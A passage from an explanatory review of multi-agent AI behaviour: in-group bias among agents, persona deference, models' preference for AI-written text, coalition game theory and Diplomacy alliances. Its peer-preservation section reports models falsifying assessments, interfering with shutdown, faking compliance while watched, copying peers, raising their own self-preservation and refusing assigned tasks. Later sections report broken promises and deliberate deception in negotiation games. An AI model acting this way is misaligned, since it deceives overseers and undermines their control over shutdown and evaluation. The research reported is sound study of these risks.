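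With labels hidden, the trust gap stayed within 0.006 of zero for all six families. Lee compares this with the finding that people discriminate by group only when something brings the group to mind. The result is better seen as a check on the simulation, because an agent can't favour its own group if it doesn't know which group its partner belongs to. Lee also looked only for divisions along the hidden labels, so this condition could not have revealed cliques like those of the robots.

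Agents normally saw up to 21 group labels per turn, because their list of trust scores gave everyone's group. In a variant, Lee showed only the agent's own label and its partner's. This was enough for all six families to favour their own group, with an effect 34 to 80 per cent as large as the original.

Only Qwen3 and Falcon had positive clustering scores. However, each agent had nine peers in its own group and ten in the other, so random ties would give a score of about −0.05 rather than zero. Relative to that baseline, the other families also moved towards clustering, though OLMo barely did.

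The agents discriminated mainly by being less friendly to outsiders. In one run, a Qwen3 agent met a Tilon and then a Kappa, and trusted both equally. It greeted the Tilon neutrally but complimented the Kappa, a member of its own group. Overall, Qwen3 agents stayed neutral 30 percentage points more often with outsiders than with members of their own group. Criticism and gossip did not increase in any model family when group labels became visible, so an auditor who counted only hostile acts would miss the bias and would also need to check who received friendly ones.

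The trust gap was still growing at turn 500, when an average pair had met fewer than three times. It could grow much wider among agents that deal with one another for months, but its size would depend on how their trust responds to each encounter, which Lee fixed in advance.

In Lee's simulations, the average gap shrank in every model family when cooperation was limited, although the statistical tests were only for increases. Sherif's work would suggest the opposite, that scarcity makes groups more hostile. The limit left agents with fewer ways to discriminate, which may explain part of the drop. It can't directly explain the drop for LLaMA, whose agents rarely used the rationed actions anyway. The two groups also weren't competing for anything, so this was a weak test of Sherif's idea.

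### Agents that share a persona

Developers often give agents personas, or characters to play, so that a team will have varied views. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, tested whether agents defer more to a partner with the same persona. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and assigned a gender or a race to each agent. Pairs of agents discussed a hard science question, with one starting from the right answer and the other from a wrong one, or debated a claim about politics or ethics. The researchers wrote the opening arguments in advance with the help of models and swapped the personas so that only the identities differed.

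In the debates, Gemini agents deferred to a partner of the same race 46 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent across all pairs. GPT-4o's figures were 69.8 and 64 per cent, and DeepSeek's were 79.2 and 75.9 per cent. Gender had similar effects. On the science questions, the differences were mostly small, and Gemini agents deferred slightly less to partners of their own race.

Besides favouring their own group, the agents showed a bias against one particular group. In debates with an agent that had no persona, White personas were the least persuasive of the four races with every model. A developer's efforts to train out racial prejudice might have produced this bias. A label such as "White" brings associations that "Kappa" does not, so Lee's invented labels are a cleaner test of bias based on membership alone.

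In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such loyalty can outweigh facts. An agent with a persona saw two peers' answers to a multiple-choice question, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a different one, and then gave its own answer. The table shows how often the agent answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, when the peers' personas differed most.

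| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o gained 34 points when the similar peer gave the correct answer, but only 5 when the dissimilar peer did. DeepSeek gained nothing from the dissimilar peer's correct answers. When the two peers' personas differed least, GPT-4o did about equally well whichever peer was right.

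The agents relied much less on similarity when they heard from one peer at a time. GPT-4o adopted a lone peer's wrong answer 38.3 per cent of the time if the peer was similar and 30.8 per cent if it wasn't. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 75.5 and 72.6 per cent, so its general tendency to defer to peers was a larger problem than its bias towards similar ones.

Some of this could be sensible inference about expertise. In the paper's sample prompt, a software engineer hears from a data scientist and from an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Anyone could reasonably trust the data scientist more on a technical question, whatever their own job. Lei and colleagues used many personas, which should balance out some of these cases. Their prompts told agents to answer immediately without showing reasoning. GPT-4o relied most on similarity in the subjects it knew least about, so a model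 that can work out the answer may show much less of the bias.

### Inherited, useful or produced by the prompt?

Favouring their own group brought Lee's agents no benefit. They had no payoffs to maximise, and the group labels predicted nothing about a partner's behaviour except the favouritism itself. Lee also tried a prompt that described competition between the groups and the advantages of sticking together. This should have strengthened a strategic bias, but the trust gap halved for Qwen3 and nearly disappeared for LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma. It grew slightly for Falcon and OLMo. The LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma agents had begun to compliment almost everybody, including members of the rival group.

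Lee takes the same result as evidence that the agents weren't simply following a cue in the prompt, but it doesn't settle the question, because agents who compliment everyone have little room to discriminate. The neutral prompt gave an agent little besides a personality, some memories, trust scores and two group labels, and a model may use the labels just because the prompt mentions them. Critics of the original experiments likewise suspected that the boys did what they thought the experimenters wanted. This objection applies more strongly to the persona studies, because their prompts ask the model to act as a particular kind of person. Lei and colleagues found that the bias fell close to zero when they hid the peers' personas, and that telling agents to disregard similarity reduced it more than two elaborate reasoning procedures did.

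A prompt can trigger a bias without being its source. One of Lee's Qwen3 agents justified its coolness towards an outsider by saying that they came "from rival groups", although its instructions never mentioned rivalry. That idea came from the model, and it is common in human writing. Together with the effect of deleting sentences from GPT-2's training posts, this suggests that the bias is most likely inherited from human text and that the prompt determines whether it appears. It is harder to judge how much later training contributes, because Lee tested no models without it.

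Real labels could be different, since an agent's employer or underlying model may help predict its behaviour, and labels might even divide AI systems from humans. To distinguish strategy from inherited bias, an experimenter could reward agents for good choices and make outsiders the more reliable partners. A strategic agent would learn to prefer the outsiders, while a biased one would be slow to switch. None of these studies tried this. In the meantime, developers can leave out any group label that an agent doesn't need for its task.

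## Do AI systems side with other AI systems against people?

If a meaningless label such as "Kappa" can make agents favour their own side, the label "AI" might make them favour other AI systems over people. Researchers have looked for this preference in how agents divide points, whose writing they choose and whether they protect other models from shutdown. People could fare worse in all of these situations even if agents had no loyalty to AI, so what a result shows depends on what the experiment compared.

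### Dividing points between agents and humans

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted Tajfel's minimal group experiment for 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent played a pupil at a boarding school and belonged to one of two random groups. It divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 1 gave the most to the member of the agent's own group, and column 7 treated both recipients equally. In a second version, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, although no real people took part.

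The researchers used three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much the outsider lost when the agent favoured its own group. The last three columns of the table show the average choice, and lower numbers mean more favouritism. When both recipients came from the same group, agents chose close to column 7 on average.

| Outsider's loss relative to the insider's gain | Column 1 (own member, outsider) | Column 7 (own member, outsider) | Others are agents | Others are "human" | "Human", after planted doubt |
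|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 12, −21 | 0, 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| Equal | 18, 6 | 12, 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| Smaller | 19, −14 | −2, −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

Agents clearly favoured their own group over other agents. One explained its choice of column 1 by writing "I want to support my own group member the most". The bias looks strongest in the last row, perhaps partly because column 1 also yields more total points there than an even split.

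When the other group was supposedly human, the bias disappeared. Wang and colleagues think the model has learned a norm of treating people fairly but applies it only when it believes it is dealing with a person. To test this, they tampered with the agents' stored profiles and memories to make the agents doubt that any real people were involved. The bias returned, and with some payoffs it was stronger than it had been between agents. A filter that kept unverified claims about identity out of the agents' memory largely removed the effect.

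As long as the agents believed the others were human, they treated them better than they treated agents from a rival group. Once an agent stops believing this, it treats the others as it would any rival group of agents, so the return of the bias does not show that agents prefer AI to people. The bias could still hurt real people, such as a customer whom an agent mistakes for a bot.

Even the bias between agents is hard to interpret. The agents were told that their final outcomes depended on what others gave them, so they had the strategic reason for favouritism that Yamagishi proposed. They were also playing schoolchildren with names, ages and hobbies, so it is unclear whether they regarded their own group as AI systems. The results come from only one small, older model.

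### Preferring text written by AI

A shopping agent that compares product descriptions could put people at a disadvantage even if it isn't told who wrote each one. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether models prefer text written by a model. The final version, published in 2025, used 109 products, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries. Each item had a description by a person and one by each of five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The same five models then chose between the human version and a model's version. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour a text for its position.

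All five models preferred product descriptions written by GPT-4 to those written by people, choosing them 77 to 95 per cent of the time. Human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time, so quality as people judge it does not fully explain the models' preference. The models chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people. Their preference was weaker for abstracts and film summaries, where they chose the AI-written text a little over 60 per cent of the time on average.

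Laurito and colleagues warn that this could lead to "implicit discrimination" against humans in general. If agents do much of the buying, a seller who writes their own product descriptions may lose sales to one who has a model write them. The seller would be harmed whatever the agents' reasons, but the word "bias" suggests that the agents favour AI authors, when they may only favour a certain style.

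If models chose text because of who wrote it, they might favour their own text most. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, checked this by re-analysing the study's public data. The table shows how often, in per cent, a model chose AI-written text over the human version.

| Material | When the model itself wrote the AI text | When another model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8 | 77.5 |
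| Paper abstracts | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| Film summaries | 67.4 | 62.0 |

Across all three sets, a model's own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. An advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin concludes that the models share a preference for model-written text, and that the data do not show any model favouring its own. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to the company's business. The analysis covers only models from 2024 or earlier, and it cites other studies in which models judging one another's answers favoured their own family by 3 to 12 points.

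A shared taste could still be loyalty to AI in general, if models prefer AI-written text because they recognise it as AI-written. The direct way to separate style from authorship is to change the authorship label and leave the text alone. Haverals and Martin (2025) did this in *The human-authorship halo*, using 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial anecdote in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and 556 people and 13 models judged which version matched the intended style better. Some saw no labels, some correct labels and some swapped labels.

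| Labels | People chose GPT-4's version | Models chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The models favoured text labelled as human-written, and their bias was about two and a half times as strong as people's. The bias also appeared when the labels were "an award-winning AI" and "a human", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. In a second study, 14 models judged one another's versions and again showed a bias against text labelled as AI-written. Haverals and Martin suggest that models picked up a human prejudice against machine creativity from their training, including the human preferences that developers use to adjust them.

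These results count strongly against the idea that models knowingly favour AI authors. They are not quite decisive, because a label that mentions humans might trigger the polite norm that Wang and colleagues propose and hide a preference that appears without labels. But the models had no such preference when they judged Queneau's and GPT-4's passages without labels. Their preference for AI-written text therefore seems to depend on the kind of text, which is easier to explain by style than by knowing favouritism. Models may give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, a mechanism Żatuchin cites from earlier work.

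### Protecting other models from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would disobey their instructions in order to protect another model. They use "peer-preservation" to mean that a model acts, without being told to, to keep another model from being shut down or deleted.

The tests were set in a fictional company called OpenBrain. The model had a routine job, such as assessing another model's work or managing the files that contained that model. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down or deleted. Nobody asked it to prevent this. Company documents or the model's own stored memory contained a record of how the two had worked together, which was cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10, respectively.

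The researchers counted a model as protecting another if it misreported the other model's performance, interfered with the shutdown process, pretended to comply only while it expected humans to be watching, or saved a copy of the other model. They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). All eight protected peers in at least some of these ways.

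Models protected a peer much more often when it had been cooperative. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro saved a copy of its peer in up to 97 per cent. These are the highest rates for particular models and tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical model would do the same. Models sometimes protected an uncooperative peer too, even when they recognised that it had been uncooperative.

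A simple strategy of returning favours (direct reciprocity) doesn't explain this pattern, because it would give an agent no reason to rescue a partner that had treated it badly. The tasks also offered no obvious reward for rescuing a good partner. However, the agents protected cooperative peers more strongly, which suggests that something like reciprocity, or at least the way people write about loyal colleagues, also played a part.

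Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly acted openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them "unethical" and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. A refusal still obstructs the person in charge, but that person knows about it and can reassign the task. A falsified assessment is more dangerous because it looks like a completed task.

Some models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in an average of 31 per cent of trials when it knew of a peer, and in 1 per cent when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports the same effect in a separate experiment on four models. Self-preservation rose from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some models in that experiment overrode the shutdown, some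 refused on principle and others complied fully, so peer-preservation is common but probably not universal.

The scenarios were artificial, but to make some of them more realistic, the researchers repeated the tests on saving a copy of a peer in two software tools that companies use to run agents. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often saved the copy there too. Google DeepMind had earlier traced much of the self-preservation in such tests to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and the behaviour almost stopped when its researchers removed that language. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

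### Would models do the same for a person?

Other researchers have since posted a replication, with advice from members of the original team. They repeated the main tests on five of the eight models, running each combination of model, task and relationship 50 times. In most tasks, models again protected peers, and did so more when the relationship had been better. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. Those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and the original team also got different results when it ran that model again. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. The 99.7 per cent figure is therefore best read as a result for one model at one time.

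The replication also added a comparison that the original study lacked, keeping the history the same but replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired if the model gave a low score. The four models tested did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. A separate model read the resulting reports and identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8 per cent of the human cases, so the tested models had evidently detected the change.

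Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Potter and colleagues suggested "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" as one explanation for why models protect their peers. Solidarity means standing by members of one's own group because they belong to it. If a model inflates scores just as readily for a human colleague, it can't be protecting AI peers mainly because they are AIs. Its behaviour would be closer to that of a manager who is reluctant to fire anyone.

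With 50 runs per condition, the difference between two rates near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Combining conditions would narrow this, but the comparison could still have missed a modest preference for AI peers. It also covered only assessment, because copying a model to another server has no human equivalent. Dismissal is also not equivalent to deletion. A model should have tried harder to save the AI if it treated deletion as death, and harder to save the person's job if it treated deletion as closing a program. Equal protection could mean that the models gave an AI's continued existence about as much weight as a human's job. The researchers ask whether models attribute too much moral standing to other agents.

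The researchers then tested how peer protection varied with model size, using five versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). Smaller versions generally protected peers more, although the rate did not fall steadily with size. This is possibly because safety training works less well in small models, or because small models take protective actions without a particular aim. The smallest version often failed to look up its history with the peer until the researchers added a reminder. Larger models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested, in which case the decline would overstate their safety in real use.

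Longer reasoning had no consistent effect. It increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and showed no clear pattern in Kimi K3. In 99 per cent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 disobeyed, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification, so confusion does not seem to explain the behaviour, at least in that model.

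The team also followed OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training. The combined rate of the four protective acts barely changed. It was 16.3 after the model had learned from example answers, 17.5 after training on preferences, and 15.1 in the final version. But saving copies of peers fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while pretending to comply rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who measured only the saving of copies would wrongly conclude that training had solved most of the problem. The later stages evidently did not create the tendency in this model, which could have come from either the original human text or the example answers.

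### Loyalty, reluctance to harm or role-play?

Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. Besides solidarity, Potter and colleagues suggest a general aversion to harming other agents. Safety training might produce this aversion by teaching a model to avoid harm without making clear whom it should avoid harming. The replication and Claude Haiku's appeals to fairness both support this second explanation.

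Potter and colleagues also list role-play as a possible explanation, in which the model recognises a familiar kind of story, about a colleague in danger or machines resisting their makers, and continues it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about an older test, in which a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. According to the article, the chatbot cared about its shutdown only because a human had told it to. That objection applies less directly to peer-preservation, because nobody told these models to care about their peers. But the documents described trusted partners and what was about to happen to them, which may be enough prompting for a model trained on human stories.

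These explanations predict different results if an experimenter changes the scenario.

| Change to the scenario | Loyalty to AI | General reluctance to harm | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person faces an equal loss instead of an AI | Protection falls | Little change | Little change if the story is otherwise the same |
| The shared history and office story disappear, but the model knows a peer will be deleted | Little change | Little change | Protection falls |
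| The model must choose between a loss to an AI and an equal loss to a person | It protects the AI | No consistent preference | It depends on the story |

The replication was close to the first test, and its result is evidence against loyalty to AI. It can't separate the other two explanations, because it used the same story for the human employee as for the AI peer. The experiment by Wang and colleagues resembles the third test, since agents divided points between a member of their own group and a supposed human. They split the points almost evenly, though only points were at stake and the agents were playing pupils. The second test would now be the most useful. An experimenter could give the tested model a plain list of software to remove, state that one item is a working AI model, and check whether the tested model still objects.

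Some models treat other AI systems as beings that can be harmed. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) observed five models in seven settings where they dealt with other models. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress and, when designing experiments on other models, to build in protections such as a way for them to leave. This fits a general concern about harm. However, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family than for others, which neither general concern nor loyalty to AI as a whole would predict. It looks more like ordinary in-group bias, with the model family as the group.

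Belonging to the same family does not guarantee cooperation. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents worked on one software project with incompatible instructions, and it reports sabotage and escalation. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, by contrast, agents took unauthorised actions to help one another. Agents' tasks and their history together may matter more than what kind of system they are.

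On present evidence, a general reluctance to harm, strengthened by a story about colleagues, explains peer-preservation better than loyalty to AI does. A falsified assessment is equally misleading whether the model acted out of kindness or solidarity, but the remedy depends on the motive. If models were loyal to AI, companies could avoid the problem by having people assess AI systems and letting models assess people. But if models are reluctant to harm anyone they know, their assessments of people are suspect too, and hiding the consequences of a low score from the assessor may help more.

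## How do agents form coalitions, and which coalitions last?

Agents with no loyalty to one another may still form a coalition if each gains by it. Whether the coalition lasts depends on what its members could get elsewhere. Economists study this with models in which a coalition must divide what it earns, and with models in which agents care only about who else is in their coalition.

### Dividing what a coalition earns

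The characteristic function v gives the amount v(S) that each coalition S can secure by itself. Suppose agents A, B and C decide by majority vote how to divide a prize of 1. One agent alone can secure nothing, so v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0. Any two can outvote the third, so v(AB) = v(AC) = v(BC) = 1, and all three together can also secure 1.

If A and B agree to take 0.5 each, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. Both gain, so B switches. A now has nothing and can offer C an even split, which C prefers to 0.4. That leaves B with nothing, so B can make the next offer, and the bargaining can go on forever.

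The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by breaking away. The payments must add up to what everyone can earn together, and the members of every coalition S must receive at least v(S) between them. In the majority game this requires

x_A + x_B ≥ 1, x_A + x_C ≥ 1 and x_B + x_C ≥ 1.

Suppose three agents have 1 to divide, and any two of them can secure all of it without the third. For no pair to gain by leaving, each pair's payments must total at least 1. Adding these three conditions counts each payment twice, so the three payments must total at least 1.5. Only 1 is available, so the core (the set of splits that no group can improve on by leaving) is empty, and some pair can overturn any split. If a pair could secure only 0.6, equal shares of a third would give each pair 0.67, and no pair would gain by leaving.

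In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to measure each agent's contribution to a coalition. If agents join one at a time and each is paid the value it adds, an agent's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders. In the three-agent majority game, where any coalition of two or more earns 1, the second agent to join adds 1 and the others add nothing. Each agent comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. This division treats the agents equally, but any two of them can do better by leaving out the third and taking 0.5 each.

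The Shapley value can be unstable even when the core isn't empty. Suppose A has a job worth 1 that needs one helper, and either B or C could help equally well. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. But the only division in the core gives A everything, because if B received any payment, C could offer to do the job for less.

Some developers use Shapley values to divide credit within a team of language-model agents. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* that these methods assume the team already exists and don't address which teams would form.

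### Choosing whom to join

In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the coalitions it could join based only on who the other members are. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) applies hedonic games to participants who train a model together, and notes that the approach works only if coalitions don't affect one another. It would not work for a price cartel, because the cartel's profits depend on what firms outside it do.

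A partition puts every agent in exactly one coalition, which may have a single member. It is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another coalition or be alone. Some games have no such partition. For example, if A wants to be with B but B wants to be alone, A will join B whenever they are apart, and B will leave whenever they are together.

The answer changes if a move requires someone's consent:

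| Whose consent a move needs | A and B apart | A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (Nash stability) | Unstable, because A joins B | Unstable, because B leaves |
| The members of the coalition an agent joins (individual stability) | Stable, because B refuses A | Unstable, because B leaves |
| Also the members it leaves behind (contractual individual stability) | Stable, because B refuses A | Stable, because A refuses to let B go |

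Suppose agent A wants to be with agent B, but B wants to be alone. If both can move freely, no arrangement is stable, because A will always join B and B will always leave. If A needs B's consent to join, the only stable outcome is that they stay apart. If B also needs A's consent to leave, being together is stable too, and B can be stuck with A. The rules for entering and leaving can therefore matter as much as what the agents want. For example, a shared workspace that any agent may enter allows free movement, while one that requires an invitation is closer to requiring consent to join.

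### Why the best partition is hard to find

A designer who controls all the agents may only want the partition with the highest total value, whether or not it is stable. Computer scientists call the search for this partition coalition-structure generation. The number of possible partitions grows so quickly with the number of agents that checking them all soon becomes impractical.

| Agents | Possible coalitions | Possible partitions |
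|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 63 | 203 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion |

Finding a stable partition is hard too. In general hedonic games, finding a Nash-stable one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Researchers often study games with simpler preferences instead. In *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026), each agent has a single number, such as an athlete's performance level, and prefers partners whose numbers are close to its own. Stable partitions always exist in the versions the paper studies, but some are much worse for the agents than others.

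Early researchers on multi-agent systems looked for good ways to divide agents into coalitions, not necessarily the best ones. In 1998, Onn Shehory and Sarit Kraus limited the size of coalitions and had the agents share the work of valuing them. The agents then repeatedly formed the best coalition still available. With 20 agents and a limit of three members, they would have to value only 1,350 coalitions instead of more than a million. The method is fast, but an early coalition may take an agent that would be more useful in a later one.

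Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues showed in 1999 how much searching is needed to guarantee finding a partition worth at least some fraction of the best one. It is enough to check the coalition of all agents and every way of splitting them in two, which makes 524,288 partitions for 20 agents. Every possible coalition appears in at least one of these. The best partition has at most 20 coalitions, so at least one of them provides a twentieth or more of its value. If no coalition has a negative value, the search is therefore certain to find a partition worth at least a twentieth of the best, and no smaller search can guarantee any fraction. This guarantee is weak, but it improves if the search continues.

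### Can language models settle into stable teams?

These methods assume that someone can calculate what each coalition is worth. Guo and colleagues instead let language models judge which team to join. They used six agents, two running on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and gave them questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 in each skill. A team's value was the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a team of k members. The members shared this value equally.

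The formula can reproduce the problem of A and B. Suppose only one skill matters, and B scores 1 while A scores 0.4. Alone, B gets 0.85 and A gets 0.25. Together they get about 0.32 each, so A wants to join and B wants to leave.

Guo and colleagues also allow for inconsistent choices. They assume that an agent reliably picks the better team only if its payoff there is higher by more than some amount ε, which they estimated at about 0.15 for GPT-4 and Claude and 0.22 for Llama. They prove that a Nash-stable partition exists under three conditions:

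- ε is less than half the smallest difference between an agent's possible payoffs.
- Replacing a team member with a more capable one never lowers the team's value.
- Any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all the teams.

The total can't rise forever, so the agents must eventually stop moving. The proof doesn't cover A and B, because A's move lowers the total from 1.10 to 0.63. The proof doesn't cover the real models either. The smallest difference in their payoffs was about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04 for the proof to apply.

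For agents this inconsistent, Guo and colleagues derive a minimum chance of reaching stability. They multiply the probabilities that the agents would repeat each of their choices if asked again, then multiply the result by the chance that consistent agents reach a stable partition. With five close choices, ten easy ones and the values they measured, this gives

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The agents reached stability in 73.2 per cent of 400 trials. This agrees with the theory, which predicts only that the rate will be above 35 per cent. That prediction uses a factor of 0.90, which the researchers took from their own trials. Using the theory's minimum for that factor, 0.38, would lower the prediction to about 15 per cent.

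Agents formed stable coalitions 73.2 per cent of the time when they followed a prompt that made them compare skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination overhead before choosing. The rate was 58.4 per cent for agents told to reason step by step and 41.8 per cent for agents who simply stated a preference. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than good judgment. However, the methods that made agents more consistent also improved their judgment of which team was better, so the data can't separate the two effects.

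A more serious problem is that the researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. According to the formula and the published skill scores, every agent would get more than 0.5 alone, less than 0.2 in any pair, and even less in a larger team. The only Nash-stable partition is therefore the one in which everyone works alone, yet the average team had about two members. Many of the teams counted as stable must have consisted of agents who said they were content although they would have got more by working alone. Such teams may hold together in practice, but they could break up if their members became better at working out their payoffs.

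Stability also fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3 per cent with four to 57.2 per cent with ten. Groups that mixed models were less stable than groups made up only of GPT-4 or Claude agents, but they answered more questions correctly.

### Alliances in Diplomacy

Guo's agents could not make or break promises. To study promises, researchers have long used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously. One player's army can support another's, so two allies can take territory that neither could take alone. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that talks between two players are private and non-binding, which can make long-term trust critical to success.

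*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Meta's Cicero, the first AI agent to play the full game as well as people. Cicero's planning program predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, and looked for moves that would benefit both Cicero and a partner. A language model then wrote messages proposing those moves. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

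*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) attributes Cicero's success at the board game Diplomacy more to tactics than to alliances. Cicero won 20 of its 24 games with people. But when copies of Cicero played one another, being able to communicate gained them at most 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards winning), which could have been chance. Playing as France rather than Russia gained them 2.8. When Cicero suggested a move to people, it persuaded them 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when people made suggestions to one another.

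Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.2 per cent of people's messages to Cicero. The difference is uncertain because their detection program was wrong about half the time when it flagged a broken commitment. People still suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They knew that some of their opponents were bots, which may have made them more suspicious.

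General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. The share of promises broken ranged from 35 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 51 per cent (Kimi K2). The models broke 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral, but 60 to 78 per cent of those to join an attack or support another player's army.

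Duffy and colleagues think the models understood which promises would restrict them most. Incompetence could explain part of the pattern, though. Neutrality only requires a player to refrain from something, while support requires a correctly written order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. They also used another language model to identify the promises and judge whether the players kept them.

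### How people and models negotiate

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with simpler tactics, where alliances matter more. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to control two of the four regions. They can see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. Players can also help an opponent by placing troops on their territory. Agreements are not binding, and the first player to reach their objective wins.

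Forty people played 82 games, each against three language-model agents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with agents only. The table compares the people with the average of six models and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
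| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

In *Cooperate to Compete*, people walked away from more negotiations than the models did, although the paper gives their deal rate as 73.5 per cent in a table and 83.5 per cent in the text. People received nearly six promises of troops for each one they gave, while the models gave more than they received. The abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than the models, but only the gap with Gemini was statistically significant, and the gap with the average model could easily be chance. A later abstract limits the claim to the best human players and the best model.

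Gemini kept more of its agreements than people did, yet it deceived its partner in 31 per cent of negotiations, judging by the private reasons it wrote down. An agent can mislead a partner about its plans and still do what it promised. There is no comparable figure for people, because the researchers could not see their private reasoning.

The researchers next changed the instructions or options of one agent at a time, over 162 starting positions:

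| Change | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| It cannot negotiate | 12.3% | – | – |
| It keeps to one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
| It asks for better terms | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| It asks for troops | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| It deceives when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

Negotiation helped, since an agent that couldn't negotiate won about half as often. A sentence or two of advice made the agents bargain better, so their generosity was probably not the best strategy they could manage. O'Neill and colleagues point to a conflict between a model's training as a helpful assistant and the demands of a competitive game. That would explain why the models accepted so many offers and gave away so many troops.

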